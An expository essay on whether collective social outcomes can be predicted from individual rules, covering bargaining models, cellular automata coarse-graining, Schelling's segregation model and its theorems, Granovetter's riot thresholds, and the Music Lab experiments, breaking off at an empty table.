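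Even in a small society, the outcome can be known and still take an extremely long time to arrive. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000), randomly chosen pairs of agents divide a pie, with each agent demanding 30%, 50% or 70% of it. If the two demands total at most 100%, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Every agent remembers the demands of its last m opponents and makes the demand that would do best on average against them, except that with a small probability ε it picks a demand at random.

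If everyone remembers only demands for 50%, everyone will demand 50%, and the fair norm sustains itself. But the population can also fall into a "fractious" state, in which some agents demand 70% and others 30%. If an agent remembers five opponents who demanded 30% and five who demanded 70%, demanding 70% would bring an average of 35% of the pie, demanding 30% would bring 30%, and demanding 50% would bring only 25%. If four had demanded 30% and six had demanded 70%, the averages would be 28%, 30% and 20%. An agent that remembers only demands for 30% and 70% never does best by demanding 50%.

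A theorem shows where the society is likely to end up, without running the model. If m is large, there are many more agents than opponents each agent remembers, and ε is small, then in the very long run the society is much more likely to be near the fair norm than in the fractious state. The theorem doesn't give the time the society will take to get there, so Axtell and colleagues estimated that by running the model many times.

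They found that the waiting time grows exponentially with the length of memory and with the number of agents. With ten agents, a memory of 13 opponents and ε at 10%, a fractious society took more than 100,000 periods on average to reach the fair norm. At a memory of 18, it took about a million. An agent bargains once per period on average, so at one bargain a day the first wait would last more than 270 years and the second about 2,700. In another run, a fractious state lasted for more than a billion periods. Its members received about a quarter of the pie each on average, half what they would have got under the fair norm.

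In principle, we could calculate the average wait exactly by solving one equation for each possible state of the society, because the chance of moving to any state depends only on the current one. But an agent that remembers ten demands in order can have 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 memories, so ten agents can be in about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> combined states. Treating the agents as interchangeable would reduce that number by a factor of a few million at most.

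Even a long wait can sometimes be estimated with a shortcut. Axtell and colleagues ran their model and found that the wait grows exponentially with the size of the society, so they could estimate it for a larger society without simulating that society, as long as the trend continued. For anyone interested in a real society, the fractious state matters more than the theorem, since no one will take part in a million bargains.

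### When a blurred picture is enough

Someone who asks whether a society will be fair doesn't need to know what every agent remembers. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld applied this idea to cellular automata. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they reported that some automata that appear to have no shortcut become predictable if we give up small-scale detail. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

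To coarse-grain an automaton, they group its cells into blocks of N and replace each block with a single cell, using a translation P that throws away information. They then look for a new automaton B that can run on the blurred picture. It must satisfy

P(T steps of the original) = one step of B on P(the start)

for every possible start. In other words, running the original automaton and then blurring the result must give the same picture as blurring first and then running B. They required this to hold exactly, not approximately.

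One of their examples is Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. We can group the cells into pairs and call a pair black only if both its cells are. A pair is then black after two steps only if it and both neighbouring pairs were black at the start, which is Rule 128 again. We can therefore follow the large black regions with half the cells and half the steps.

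Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained descriptions for automata in every class of Wolfram's classification, including some that can carry out any computation. They also argued that the probability that an automaton has such a description approaches 1 as the blocks get larger. This is strong evidence that a system with no shortcut in full detail can still have one at a coarser level. Bedau's supercalculator might have to follow every cell to predict the exact pattern, but not to predict a coarse-grained one.

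How useful the blurred picture is depends on what P throws away. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is Rule 110, which can run any program. Its coarse-grained version can be Rule 0, which turns every cell white from the first step onwards. The condition above implies that, whatever the start, every block is white after the original has run for T steps. A black block can therefore only stand for arrangements that Rule 110 never produces in T steps, and the blurred picture correctly predicts only that these arrangements will be absent. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched through every possible P for small blocks and accepted any that worked, whereas social scientists usually decide first what they want to know, such as how segregated a city will be.

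The Game of Life shows how a natural choice can go wrong. Mean-field theory replaces a cell's particular neighbours with their average effect. If a proportion p of the cells are alive and scattered at random, the proportion alive at the next step should be

28p³(1 − p)⁶ + 56p³(1 − p)⁵

The first term counts living cells with exactly two living neighbours, and the second counts all cells with exactly three. If half the cells are alive at the start, applying the formula repeatedly gives a population that settles at about 37% of cells. In actual runs of the game, the population falls to about 3%. The formula fails because the survivors are not scattered at random. A cell in a stable block of four has three living neighbours, whereas a randomly placed cell at a density of 3% would have about 0.25 on average.

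Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that mean-field models fitted to simulation data easily predict the density of live cells in the Game of Life, but that one built from the rules for individual cells fails badly. Schmickl presents this as a route to strong emergence. But we can deduce the density from the rules by running the game, so it is not strongly emergent. The failure shows only that one approximation built from the rules was poor.

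Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that computational irreducibility rules out prediction only if we demand it for every case, over unlimited time or with perfect precision. The halting problem rules out a single algorithm that can tell whether any given program will stop, but not a collection of algorithms that each work for many programs. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way to find the best seating plan for every large group in which friends must share a table and enemies must not, yet people often find good plans. Scientists never demand perfect precision from a weather forecast, so they have no reason to demand it here. On this view, if Bedau and Huneman insist on perfect prediction, they must count nearly everything in nature as emergent, but if they relax the standard, irreducibility no longer guarantees that anything is emergent.

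This criticism is right about what irreducibility guarantees, but a relaxed standard doesn't guarantee a shortcut either. Bedau himself described patterns that we can predict only in outline. When he required a living cell to have exactly three living neighbours to survive, every starting arrangement he tried collapsed into a few small, stable or blinking patterns. Anyone who has watched enough runs can forecast this collapse, but Bedau knew no way to tell which patterns would remain except to run the game. Similarly, in his traffic example, a transit strike puts so many cars on the road that there will be a jam whichever drivers set out, so we can predict that everyone will be late without tracing each car.

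Whether a shortcut exists therefore depends on the question as well as the system. A shortcut is least likely for predicting the exact state of a complicated model far in the future, and most likely for averages that would hardly change if the agents had started somewhere else. Knowing that a model can run any program doesn't tell us whether a social scientist's particular question about it has a shortcut. Researchers have to look for one in the particular model, as mathematicians have done with some success for Thomas Schelling's model of segregation.

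## What does Schelling's segregation model show about predicting patterns from preferences?

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation individual choices could produce without anyone organising it. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he answered this question with models simple enough for readers to try at home with pennies and nickels. Researchers have since run his model many thousands of times on computers, and mathematicians have proved how some versions behave.

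### Twelve people in a line

Schelling placed 70 people of two kinds at random along a line and gave them all the same rule:

- A person's neighbours are the four nearest people on each side. People near an end count the neighbours they have.
- A person is content if at least half of these neighbours are of the same kind.
- A discontented person moves to the nearest point where at least half the neighbours will be of the same kind, and squeezes in there. "Nearest" means passing the fewest people.
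- Discontented people take turns from left to right. Those who have become content by the time their turn comes stay put, and those who become discontented along the way wait for the next round.

Nobody looks ahead to what others will do.

A shorter line shows how the rule works. Suppose six As and six Bs start in the order A A B A B A A B B A B B, numbered 1 to 12 by starting place, and each counts only the two nearest people on each side as neighbours. Persons 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10 are discontented. Person 3, for example, is a B with three As and one B for neighbours.

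We can measure segregation by counting the pairs of neighbours who are of the same kind. The line has 21 such pairs.

| Step | The line afterwards | Pairs of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A A B A B A A B B A B B | 8 (38%) |
| Person 3 passes three people to the right | A A A B A B A B B A B B | 10 (48%) |
| Person 5 passes two to the right | A A A A B B A B B A B B | 10 (48%) |
| Person 7 passes two to the left | A A A A A B B B B A B B | 14 (67%) |
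| Person 8 is now content and stays | A A A A A B B B B A B B | 14 (67%) |
| Person 10 passes four to the left | A A A A A A B B B B B B | 18 (86%) |

Everybody is now content, and the two kinds have separated completely. The line A A A B B B A A A B B B would also have satisfied everybody, with only 12 pairs of the same kind (57%). The extra segregation comes from the moves, because each person who leaves a group made up mostly of the other kind makes both that group and the one they join more uniform.

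In Schelling's line of 70, 26 people were discontented at the start. After they had taken their turns, eight others had become discontented, and after a second round everybody was content. The line then consisted of six blocks averaging about 12 people, although blocks of five would have been enough to satisfy everyone. People wanted at least half their neighbours to be like themselves, and on average 81.5% were.

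### The checkerboard

Schelling also scattered 138 people over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. A person's neighbours were those on the eight surrounding squares, and anyone discontented moved to the nearest empty square that satisfied them. When everyone wanted at least half their neighbours to be of their own kind and Schelling worked from the centre of the board outwards, about four-fifths of the average person's neighbours ended up being like them. Working from the top left corner of the same starting board gave a different and even more segregated map. He noted that the order of moves greatly affected the particular outcome but not its general character.

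When people demanded that only about a third of their neighbours be of their own group, segregation was slight, with fewer than three like neighbours for every two unlike ones. Segregation rose steeply as the demand increased from about 35% to 50%. A higher demand makes more people discontented at the start, gives each mover more neighbours of their own group, and causes each move to upset more of the people who were content.

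Anyone can repeat the experiment with the version included in NetLogo, where agents who want at least 30% of their neighbours to be the same colour end up with 70% on average. Schelling found less segregation, even though his agents wanted a slightly higher share of similar neighbours. One likely reason is that NetLogo's agents move to random empty spots, whereas Schelling's moved to the nearest satisfactory one.

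The outcome depends heavily on how people search for a new place. In *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025) kept Schelling's rule for who is content and tried 54 procedures for moving. Under 14 of them, the population went from mixed to segregated as the demand for similar neighbours rose. Under 20, it became segregated but stopped being segregated at still higher demands, because people could no longer find places that satisfied them. Ten procedures left it mixed at every demand, and under the other ten the result depended on how far people searched. When people looked nearby first, they upset only the neighbourhoods around them, and segregation set in at a demand of about 0.45. When they searched the whole grid, it set in at about 0.35.

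People's preferences about neighbours therefore do not determine the pattern by themselves. To predict it, a modeller also needs to know how people look for a new home, which is as much a part of the individual's rule as the preference.

Inferring the preferences from the pattern is just as unreliable. In one of Schelling's trials, people wanted three neighbours like themselves and did not care how many of the others were different. Just over 75% of neighbours ended up alike, only slightly less than when people refused to be in a minority.

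### A threshold without a phase transition

In *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, Rifaki (2026) ran the checkerboard model more than 12,500 times, with people moving to random empty squares. On grids from 20 to 320 squares wide, the pattern changed from mixed to segregated at a demand of about 0.275.

Rifaki also proved, without running the model, that as the share of like neighbours people demand rises, the outcome of a given run can change only when that share passes one of 23 values. These are the only shares of like neighbours that a person with at most eight neighbours can have, and none of them lies between 1/4 and 2/7. Two runs with demands of 26% and 28%, the same starting grid and the same seed will therefore go through exactly the same moves.

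The change to segregation depends most on whether the share of like neighbours that people demand passes one-quarter. Someone with two like neighbours out of eight then becomes discontented, and the share of people discontented at the start rises from about 6% to 11%. Each departure may also upset the neighbours left behind. If each move upsets R other people on average, and they move too, the average chain has 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) moves. Rifaki calculated R from the rule by assuming that people are scattered at random, and got 0.37 for a demand of 0.30, which gives an average chain of about 1.6 moves. In simulations, the average was within 15% of the formula for demands up to 0.325. For demands of 0.375 and above, the formula gave chains about twice as long as the simulated ones, probably because the chains overlapped.

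Physicists had hoped to treat this change as a phase transition of the kind Anderson discussed, in which distant parts of the system fluctuate together, so the behaviour depends on the system's size. Gauvin and colleagues had reported that on grids up to 60 squares wide, the change resembled a phase transition in the Ising model of a magnet. Rifaki found instead that the threshold did not drift as the grid grew, and that the fluctuations shrank as if the grid consisted of many independent patches. This makes prediction easier, because results from a moderately large grid should hold for a much larger one.

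### From surprise to theorem

Schelling relied on experiments in his 1971 article, and for decades most of what people knew about the model came from simulations. McKenzie points out that researchers did not map which settings lead to segregation until 2009. Hayes (2013) wrote in a magazine column that people had simulated dozens of variants but had established little about the model with mathematical certainty.

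The outcome is hard to predict mainly because the process can stop in a huge number of different arrangements. Peyton Young addressed this by letting people occasionally make a swap that harmed them. He proved that if such mistakes are rare enough, a ring of people will almost certainly be completely segregated in the very long run.

*An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues, 2012) contains the first proof for a version of the model in which people never move by mistake. In it, n people of two types, assigned by coin toss, live around a ring. Each person looks at the w nearest people on each side and is content if at least half of those 2w + 1 people, counting themselves, are of their own type. At each step, two randomly chosen discontented people of opposite types swap places if both would then be content.

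The proof relies on what Brandt and colleagues call a firewall, a row of at least w + 1 people of the same kind. Each of them has at least w like neighbours, so at least w + 1 of the 2w + 1 people in their neighbourhood, counting themselves, are of their own kind. They stay content whatever happens outside the row, so they never move. In the line of twelve, where w is 2, any three As in a row are a firewall, and a block of Bs can't grow past them.

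Brandt and colleagues showed that a chance surplus of one kind, which is common in a random ring, has a reasonable chance of growing into a firewall. As a result, firewalls of both kinds very probably form on both sides of any given person, within a distance that grows only as a power of w. The average block length therefore doesn't depend on n, the number of people in the ring, as long as n is much larger than w.

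Brandt and colleagues describe the result as nearly integrated, whereas Schelling described his similar line as strikingly segregated, because they were looking at different macro properties. Schelling counted each person's neighbours, most of whom are of that person's own type even in a block of 12. Brandt and colleagues compared the size of the blocks with the whole society, and a block of 12 is tiny in a large society.

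In *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation*, Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013) varied τ, the share of like neighbours that people demand.

| Demand τ | What happens on a very large ring |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Hardly anybody ever moves |
| Between about 0.353 and 0.5 | Most people end up in blocks whose length grows exponentially with w |
| Exactly 0.5 | Block length grows only as a power of w, as Brandt and colleagues proved |
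| Above 0.5 | The two kinds eventually separate completely |

The second row is surprising because, within that range, a higher demand leads to shorter blocks, so less tolerant people end up less segregated.

The reason lies in two things that are both rare at the start when w is large. One is a discontented person. The other is a "stable" stretch, a row of w + 1 people that contains so many of one kind that those people will always be content. At low demands stable stretches are much more common than discontented people, so any disturbance soon runs into one and stops. The two become equally likely, roughly speaking, at the value κ that solves

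(1/2 − κ)<sup>1 − 2κ</sup> = (1 − κ)<sup>2 − 2κ</sup>

which is about 0.353.

Above κ, discontented people are more common than stable stretches. When one of them leaves, others of the same kind nearby may become discontented and leave too, until a firewall of the other kind forms. The firewall then spreads, because the people at its edge are now outnumbered. It stops only at a stable stretch or a firewall of the opposite kind. Discontented people are still rare, so firewalls start far apart and can spread a long way.

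A higher demand makes more people discontented. With 60 neighbours on each side, about 0.2% of people start out discontented if everybody demands 38%, but about 12% do if everybody demands 45%. Firewalls then start closer together, so each has less room to grow.

The theorem assumes a ring, a random start with both kinds equally likely, swaps between discontented people, a large w and a much larger population. Barmpalias and colleagues do not say how large w must be, so the theorem may not hold for a town where people care only about eight neighbours. For two-dimensional grids, *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) proves that the size of one-colour regions grows exponentially with the area of a neighbourhood if the demand is just below one-half. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye worked out most of the remaining cases in *Unperturbed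 Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions* (2015).

In 1971 nobody could have derived the typical length of a block in the ring version of Schelling's model from the rule its individuals follow. By 2013 mathematicians could, so the length was no longer emergent in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, which depends on the available theory, even though the individuals had not changed. The theory also showed that less tolerance does not always mean more segregation, contrary to what someone who had only read Schelling would probably have guessed.

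### The shape of a preference, and a mistake in a program

Schelling's people are as happy with 50% like neighbours as with 100%, and as unhappy with 49% as with none. In 2006 the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare asked what would happen if people responded to every small change in the mix, and also sometimes chose a worse neighbourhood by chance. In their model the probability that a person picks home j out of all those available is

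e<sup>βF(x<sub>j</sub>)</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>βF(x<sub>k</sub>)</sup>

where x is the share of like neighbours at a home and F(x) is how desirable that makes it. In the threshold version, F is 1 if x is at least one-half and 0 otherwise. In the linear version, F(x) = x. The number β sets how much the mix counts compared with chance. When β is 0 people choose at random, and when it is very large they nearly always choose the most desirable home.

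Bruch and Mare reported that segregation largely disappeared under the linear version, and concluded that segregation depended on thresholds. They argued that if a white family moves into a black area by chance, the area becomes slightly more attractive to other white families, who are then more likely to follow, whereas people with thresholds do not notice such a small change.

Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, could not reproduce Bruch and Mare's result. Bruch and Mare had shown results for linear preferences only at β = 1, and had written that values from 5 to 55 gave similar ones. At β = 1, people choose very randomly. If half the empty homes meet a person's threshold, that person still picks one of the others about 27% of the time. At β = 55, van de Rijt and colleagues found high segregation with both threshold and linear preferences,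 and more with linear ones.

They first suspected their own program, so two programmers wrote the model separately in different languages, and the results agreed. They then turned to a simplified model from Bruch and Mare's own appendix, which has only two neighbourhoods. If m is the share of one group living in "its" neighbourhood, the share at the next step is

e<sup>βm</sup> / (e<sup>βm</sup> + e<sup>β(1 − m)</sup>)

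Starting from complete segregation with β = 1, m falls from 100% to 73%, 61%, 56% and on towards 50%, or complete integration. With β = 3, it falls to 95%, then 94%, and settles at about 93%. Van de Rijt and colleagues proved that integration is the only equilibrium when β is below 2 and is unstable when β is above 2. In this case a short calculation can replace a simulation, and they also used it to check whose program was wrong.

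In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare confirmed that an error in their code had made their results for varying β wrong. They also withdrew their claim that realistic preferences would not produce high segregation, because the corrected model did produce it when they used preferences from a 1992 survey in Detroit. In that survey, white respondents preferred areas with more white people, while black respondents preferred mixed ones. If everybody had the black respondents' preferences, segregation would be very low.

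The two sides kept disagreeing about the shape of preferences. Bruch and Mare argued that the linear version only looked more segregated at β = 55 because van de Rijt and colleagues had stopped after a million steps. In longer runs, the linear version reached its maximum after about three million steps, and the threshold version slowly caught up. This is a good objection, because a model may still be changing when a run is stopped. Van de Rijt and colleagues also found that people who prefer an even mix can end up segregated if they care about small changes in the mix. Bruch and Mare replied that this depends on a preference that peaks sharply at exactly 50%, and that integration is stable when people are about equally happy with a range of mixed neighbourhoods.

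Joshua Epstein's claim that every run of a program is a deduction still holds after this episode, but it needs some care, because the faulty program correctly deduced its results from different rules than the ones in the article. Readers of a published simulation therefore have to trust that the program contains the rules the article describes. A second program or a theorem makes that much easier to believe.

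### What the model now lets us predict

As in any agent-based model, we can deduce the final map from the full microspecification by running the model. Mathematicians can now also answer some questions without running it, such as how block lengths grow on a large ring and at what β two neighbourhoods will stop mixing. These results do not give the exact map, which changes with the order of moves. The threshold of about 0.275 on the ordinary checkerboard still comes from simulations.

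The model is less accurate at predicting what real people do. *Using Gamified Experiments to Tame Complexity* compares boards that human players produced with 10,000 simulated runs from each of the same starting positions. The average simulated run ended with a segregation score between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the starting position. The human players' scores were significantly lower every time.

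Schelling never claimed that his model explained American segregation as a whole. He left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and thought that individual choice might rank only third behind them on grounds of civil rights and social equity. *The Schelling Model* (online notes, 2012, last updated 2025) goes further, calling the model extremely beautiful but denying that it has anything to do with how racial segregation actually arose in the United States. Brandt and colleagues note that studies of large cities find patterns between random and completely segregated, as on their ring. This is weak support for the model, because many other processes would also produce something in between.

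*SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a more demanding test, using Chicago. Segregation is often measured by the index of dissimilarity, the share of one group that would have to move for every district to have the same mix. In the 2010 census, the index for black and white residents of Chicago was 0.835. The project lists factors that Schelling's model leaves out, including the city's irregular geography, differences between groups' preferences, and concerns such as schools, safety and rent. It represents about 2.65 million residents with 19,235 simulated households, disturbs the real pattern, and tests whether the households restore it. Success would show that the households' choices can maintain segregation, but not how Chicago became segregated, because the households start from a disturbed version of the existing pattern.

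## Do people's separate dispositions predict what a crowd will do?

Schelling's people decide whether to move by looking at their neighbours. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter extended this idea to any choice between two actions that depends on how many others have chosen each one. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. His other examples included strikes, rumours, voting and walking out of a boring lecture.

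A threshold belongs to one person but describes how that person responds to others, so someone who knows everyone's threshold knows more than what each person is like alone.

### One hundred people in a square

Granovetter imagines 100 people milling around in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 will riot even if nobody else does, and breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

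He then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining in, so the riot ends with one rioter.

The two crowds have 99 people in common, and their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. Granovetter suggests that newspapers would still describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Both reports would be wrong about the people, so inferring people's dispositions from a crowd's behavior is as risky as predicting the crowd's behavior from their dispositions.

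A researcher who studied each person alone would find one window-breaker in each crowd. A forecast of one rioter would be right for the second crowd but 99 too low for the first. A researcher who knew all 100 thresholds could work out both outcomes by hand. But one who knew 99 of them exactly and was off by one on the last might forecast no better than the researcher who had studied people alone.

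The effect of an error depends on whose threshold is wrong. In the first crowd, if we raise the threshold of the person who needs 60 others to 61, the riot stops at 60 people, but if we lower it to 59, everybody still riots.

### Where a crowd settles

Granovetter gives a general rule for working out the result. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or less, and let r(t) be the share who have joined after t rounds. The people rioting in the next round are those whose thresholds the current riot meets, so

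r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, meaning that the share of people rioting equals the share whose thresholds have been met. In this simple version nobody goes home, so the crowd always reaches such a point. The rule is a modest shortcut, because it lets us find the size of the riot without following any particular person.

The uniform spread of thresholds from 0 to 99 is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution (a bell curve) in a crowd of 100. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2.

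We can see why by applying the rule to a very large crowd. With a standard deviation of 12, the share rioting rises to 2%, then 3%, and stops at about 4%, because only 4% of people have thresholds of 4% or less. With a standard deviation of 13, slightly more people have very low thresholds, so the riot grows slowly at first but doesn't stall. The shares in successive rounds are about 3%, 4%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 16%, 23%, 45%, 94% and 100%.

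Granovetter could find no obvious sociological reason for such a small change to have such a large effect. He also pointed out that sociologists usually look at average preferences, which are identical in the two cases. Researchers who surveyed 100 people from a population near the critical point would typically misestimate the standard deviation by about 0.9, so they could easily mistake 12 for 13.

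### Many crowds instead of one

Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, and each crowd is a random sample of 100 of them. Granovetter calculated that 37% of such crowds would contain no instigator (a person with a threshold of 0), so nobody would riot. Another 14% would have one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1, so only the instigator would riot. Just over half would therefore produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

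We can also calculate how often everybody would riot. Mathematicians who studied a puzzle about drivers looking for parking spaces found a formula that applies here. For n people with random thresholds from 0 to n − 1, the chance that everyone joins is

(n + 1)<sup>n − 1</sup> / n<sup>n</sup>

For two people this is 3/4, because the riot fails only if both have a threshold of 1. For 100 people it is about 2.7%.

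These figures predict how often each outcome would occur over many crowds. A forecaster who knows the city's thresholds but not who will turn up can give these frequencies and still be unable to say what will happen on Saturday. To predict Saturday's outcome, the forecaster needs the thresholds of the people who come. The two forecasts also need different tests. One crowd is enough to refute the claim that everybody will riot on Saturday, but checking the claim that everybody riots 2.7% of the time takes many crowds.

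Granovetter used this difference to reinterpret a study of American cities in the 1960s. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman had found that the best predictor of how many racial disorders a city had was the size of its black population. Suppose every gathering in every city has the same 10% chance of becoming a large riot. A small community with one gathering has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, while a larger community with ten gatherings has a 35% chance. The larger community would probably have a large riot even if its members were no more inclined to riot than those of the small one. Similarly, if only one of two cities with identical populations has a riot, chance alone may explain it.

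### Friends and mistakes

So far, each person has watched the whole crowd and weighted everyone equally. Granovetter also considered what happens if friends count twice as much as strangers. Suppose a person with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, and 48 people are rioting. The person has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them are rioting. Counting each friend twice gives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins.

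Granovetter's team simulated many random friendship networks. With thresholds from 0 to 99, almost any kind of network disrupted the 100-person riot, and most often only one person rioted. In the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, friendships made little difference, and the riot rarely grew beyond five or ten people. The thresholds alone were therefore nearly enough to predict the second crowd's behaviour, but predicting the first's also required knowing the network.

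Real people also don't follow their thresholds exactly. We might expect that to make crowds even harder to predict, but Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that it can have the opposite effect. In their version, a person with threshold T acts with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>m(T − L)</sup>)

where L is the percentage of the group already acting and m sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. They mostly used m = 0.2. At that value, someone whose threshold is 5 points above the current level joins anyway about 27% of the time, and someone whose threshold is 25 points above it does so less than 1% of the time. People can also drop out again.

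Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from a normal distribution at Granovetter's critical point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, participation spread to nearly everyone in about a quarter of the crowds and failed in the rest. When people occasionally made mistakes, participation rose to nearly 100% in every crowd within about 25 rounds. A riot that stalls because nobody has the next threshold can restart when someone joins by mistake.

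The effect depends on the group's size and on how keen its members are to act. Groups of ten remained nearly as unpredictable as before, because they had wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people to make a helpful mistake. In groups less interested in acting, failure was a safe prediction when people followed their thresholds exactly. Mistakes let some of these groups succeed, which made the outcome harder to predict. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

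### Measuring thresholds in Korean villages

Thresholds are difficult to measure before people act. Granovetter suggested inferring them from the order in which people had acted in some places, relating them to characteristics such as education, and using that relation to predict thresholds elsewhere.

David Dozier tried this in a 1977 thesis, using records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He estimated how women's characteristics related to their thresholds in 18 villages, used that to predict the thresholds of women in the other five, and then applied Granovetter's rule to predict how many would adopt. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those from ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were close to perfect.

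Dozier's success suggests that rough knowledge of thresholds is sometimes enough to predict the outcome. Granovetter had expected good forecasts where small changes in thresholds make little difference to the result. But he also warned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices, so the success was partly hindsight.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

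Riots and family planning happen only once in each place, so researchers cannot see what else the same people might have done. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating a small music market and running it several times. They wanted to know why hit songs are so much more successful than average when experts so often fail to predict them.

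Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website popular with American teenagers. They listened to as many songs as they liked, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it. The site randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. The 20% in the "independent" group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, called "worlds", received 10% each. People in a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

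Salganik and colleagues did this twice, with about 7,150 people each time, so each world had roughly 700 visitors and the independent group 1,400. In experiment 1 the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In experiment 2 they appeared in a single column, with each world's most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore. People in the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in experiment 1 and almost a 50% chance in experiment 2 (Salganik and Watts 2009, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*).

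A song's success was its market share, its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. To measure inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient,

G = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |m<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>j</sub>| / (2S Σ<sub>k</sub> m<sub>k</sub>)

where m<sub>i</sub> is the share of song i and S is the number of songs. It is 0 if every song has the same share, and approaches 1 if one song takes everything. They measured a song's unpredictability by the average difference between its market shares in two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds. A song with a 10% share in one world and 2% in another contributes a difference of 8 points for that pair. They then averaged over the songs.

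Two groups of independent listeners would also differ a little because they contain different people. To find out how much, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves.

In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners, and it was more unpredictable. The worlds' Gini coefficients ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in experiment 1 and from 0.45 to 0.56 in experiment 2, where the coefficient for independent listeners was 0.19. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, although a difference that large had about a 6% probability of arising by chance.

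### How far does independent taste predict success?

The independent group's choices show what people like when they do not know what others have chosen. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share in that group with its share in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The shares of the most appealing songs varied most from world to world, so flops were easier to predict than hits.

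Salganik and colleagues concluded that when people influence one another, prediction has inherent limits, whatever the forecaster's skill or information. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that knowing the songs and the population's tastes is not enough to predict a song's share. The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of people, but they contained different individuals who arrived in different orders, much like Granovetter's random crowds. The experiment leaves open whether a forecaster could predict a song's share by also knowing each visitor's tastes, how strongly each visitor responded to download counts, and the order of arrival. No record company has this information, so the limit is real in practice.

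Salganik and Watts connect the experiment with Anderson's "More Is Different", citing it on the difficulty of reducing group behaviour to individual psychology, but they do not conclude that facts about individuals are useless. A song's average success over the eight worlds was strongly related to its independent appeal, and they speculate that the relation would be stronger over thousands of worlds. Independent taste would then predict a song's average success well, though its success in any one world could still be far from that average.

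### Do the better songs win in the end?

Arnout van de Rijt thinks that such markets largely correct themselves. He defines the better of two options as the one most people choose when they cannot see others' choices. The worse option can stay ahead only if people choose it at least as often as earlier people did.

He gives the example of an option that only 15% of people would choose independently but 95% of the first choosers happen to pick. Suppose everybody is swayed halfway towards the majority. The next group then chooses it 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, the combined figure falls to 75%, and the group after that chooses it only 45% of the time. The option's share keeps falling until it is back at 15%. Granovetter's rule applies again, since the process settles only where the share of people choosing the option equals the share who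 have already chosen it.

Salganik and Watts put such a process to a harder test in an experiment published in 2008. After visitors had built up a chart in the usual way, the researchers inverted it in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom with the lowest download count and the least popular at the top with the highest. Later visitors downloaded the worse songs more than they otherwise would have.

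van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and compared each song with the one whose place it had taken. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had put the worse song ahead, and in every one of these the worse song's advantage shrank afterwards. Among the later visitors, the song that had been top before the swap beat the one that had been bottom by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before anyone could see whether all the better songs would have recovered.

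van de Rijt also divided the downloads in each of the original worlds into an earlier and a later half, and compared the ranking of songs in each half with the independent ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

| | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
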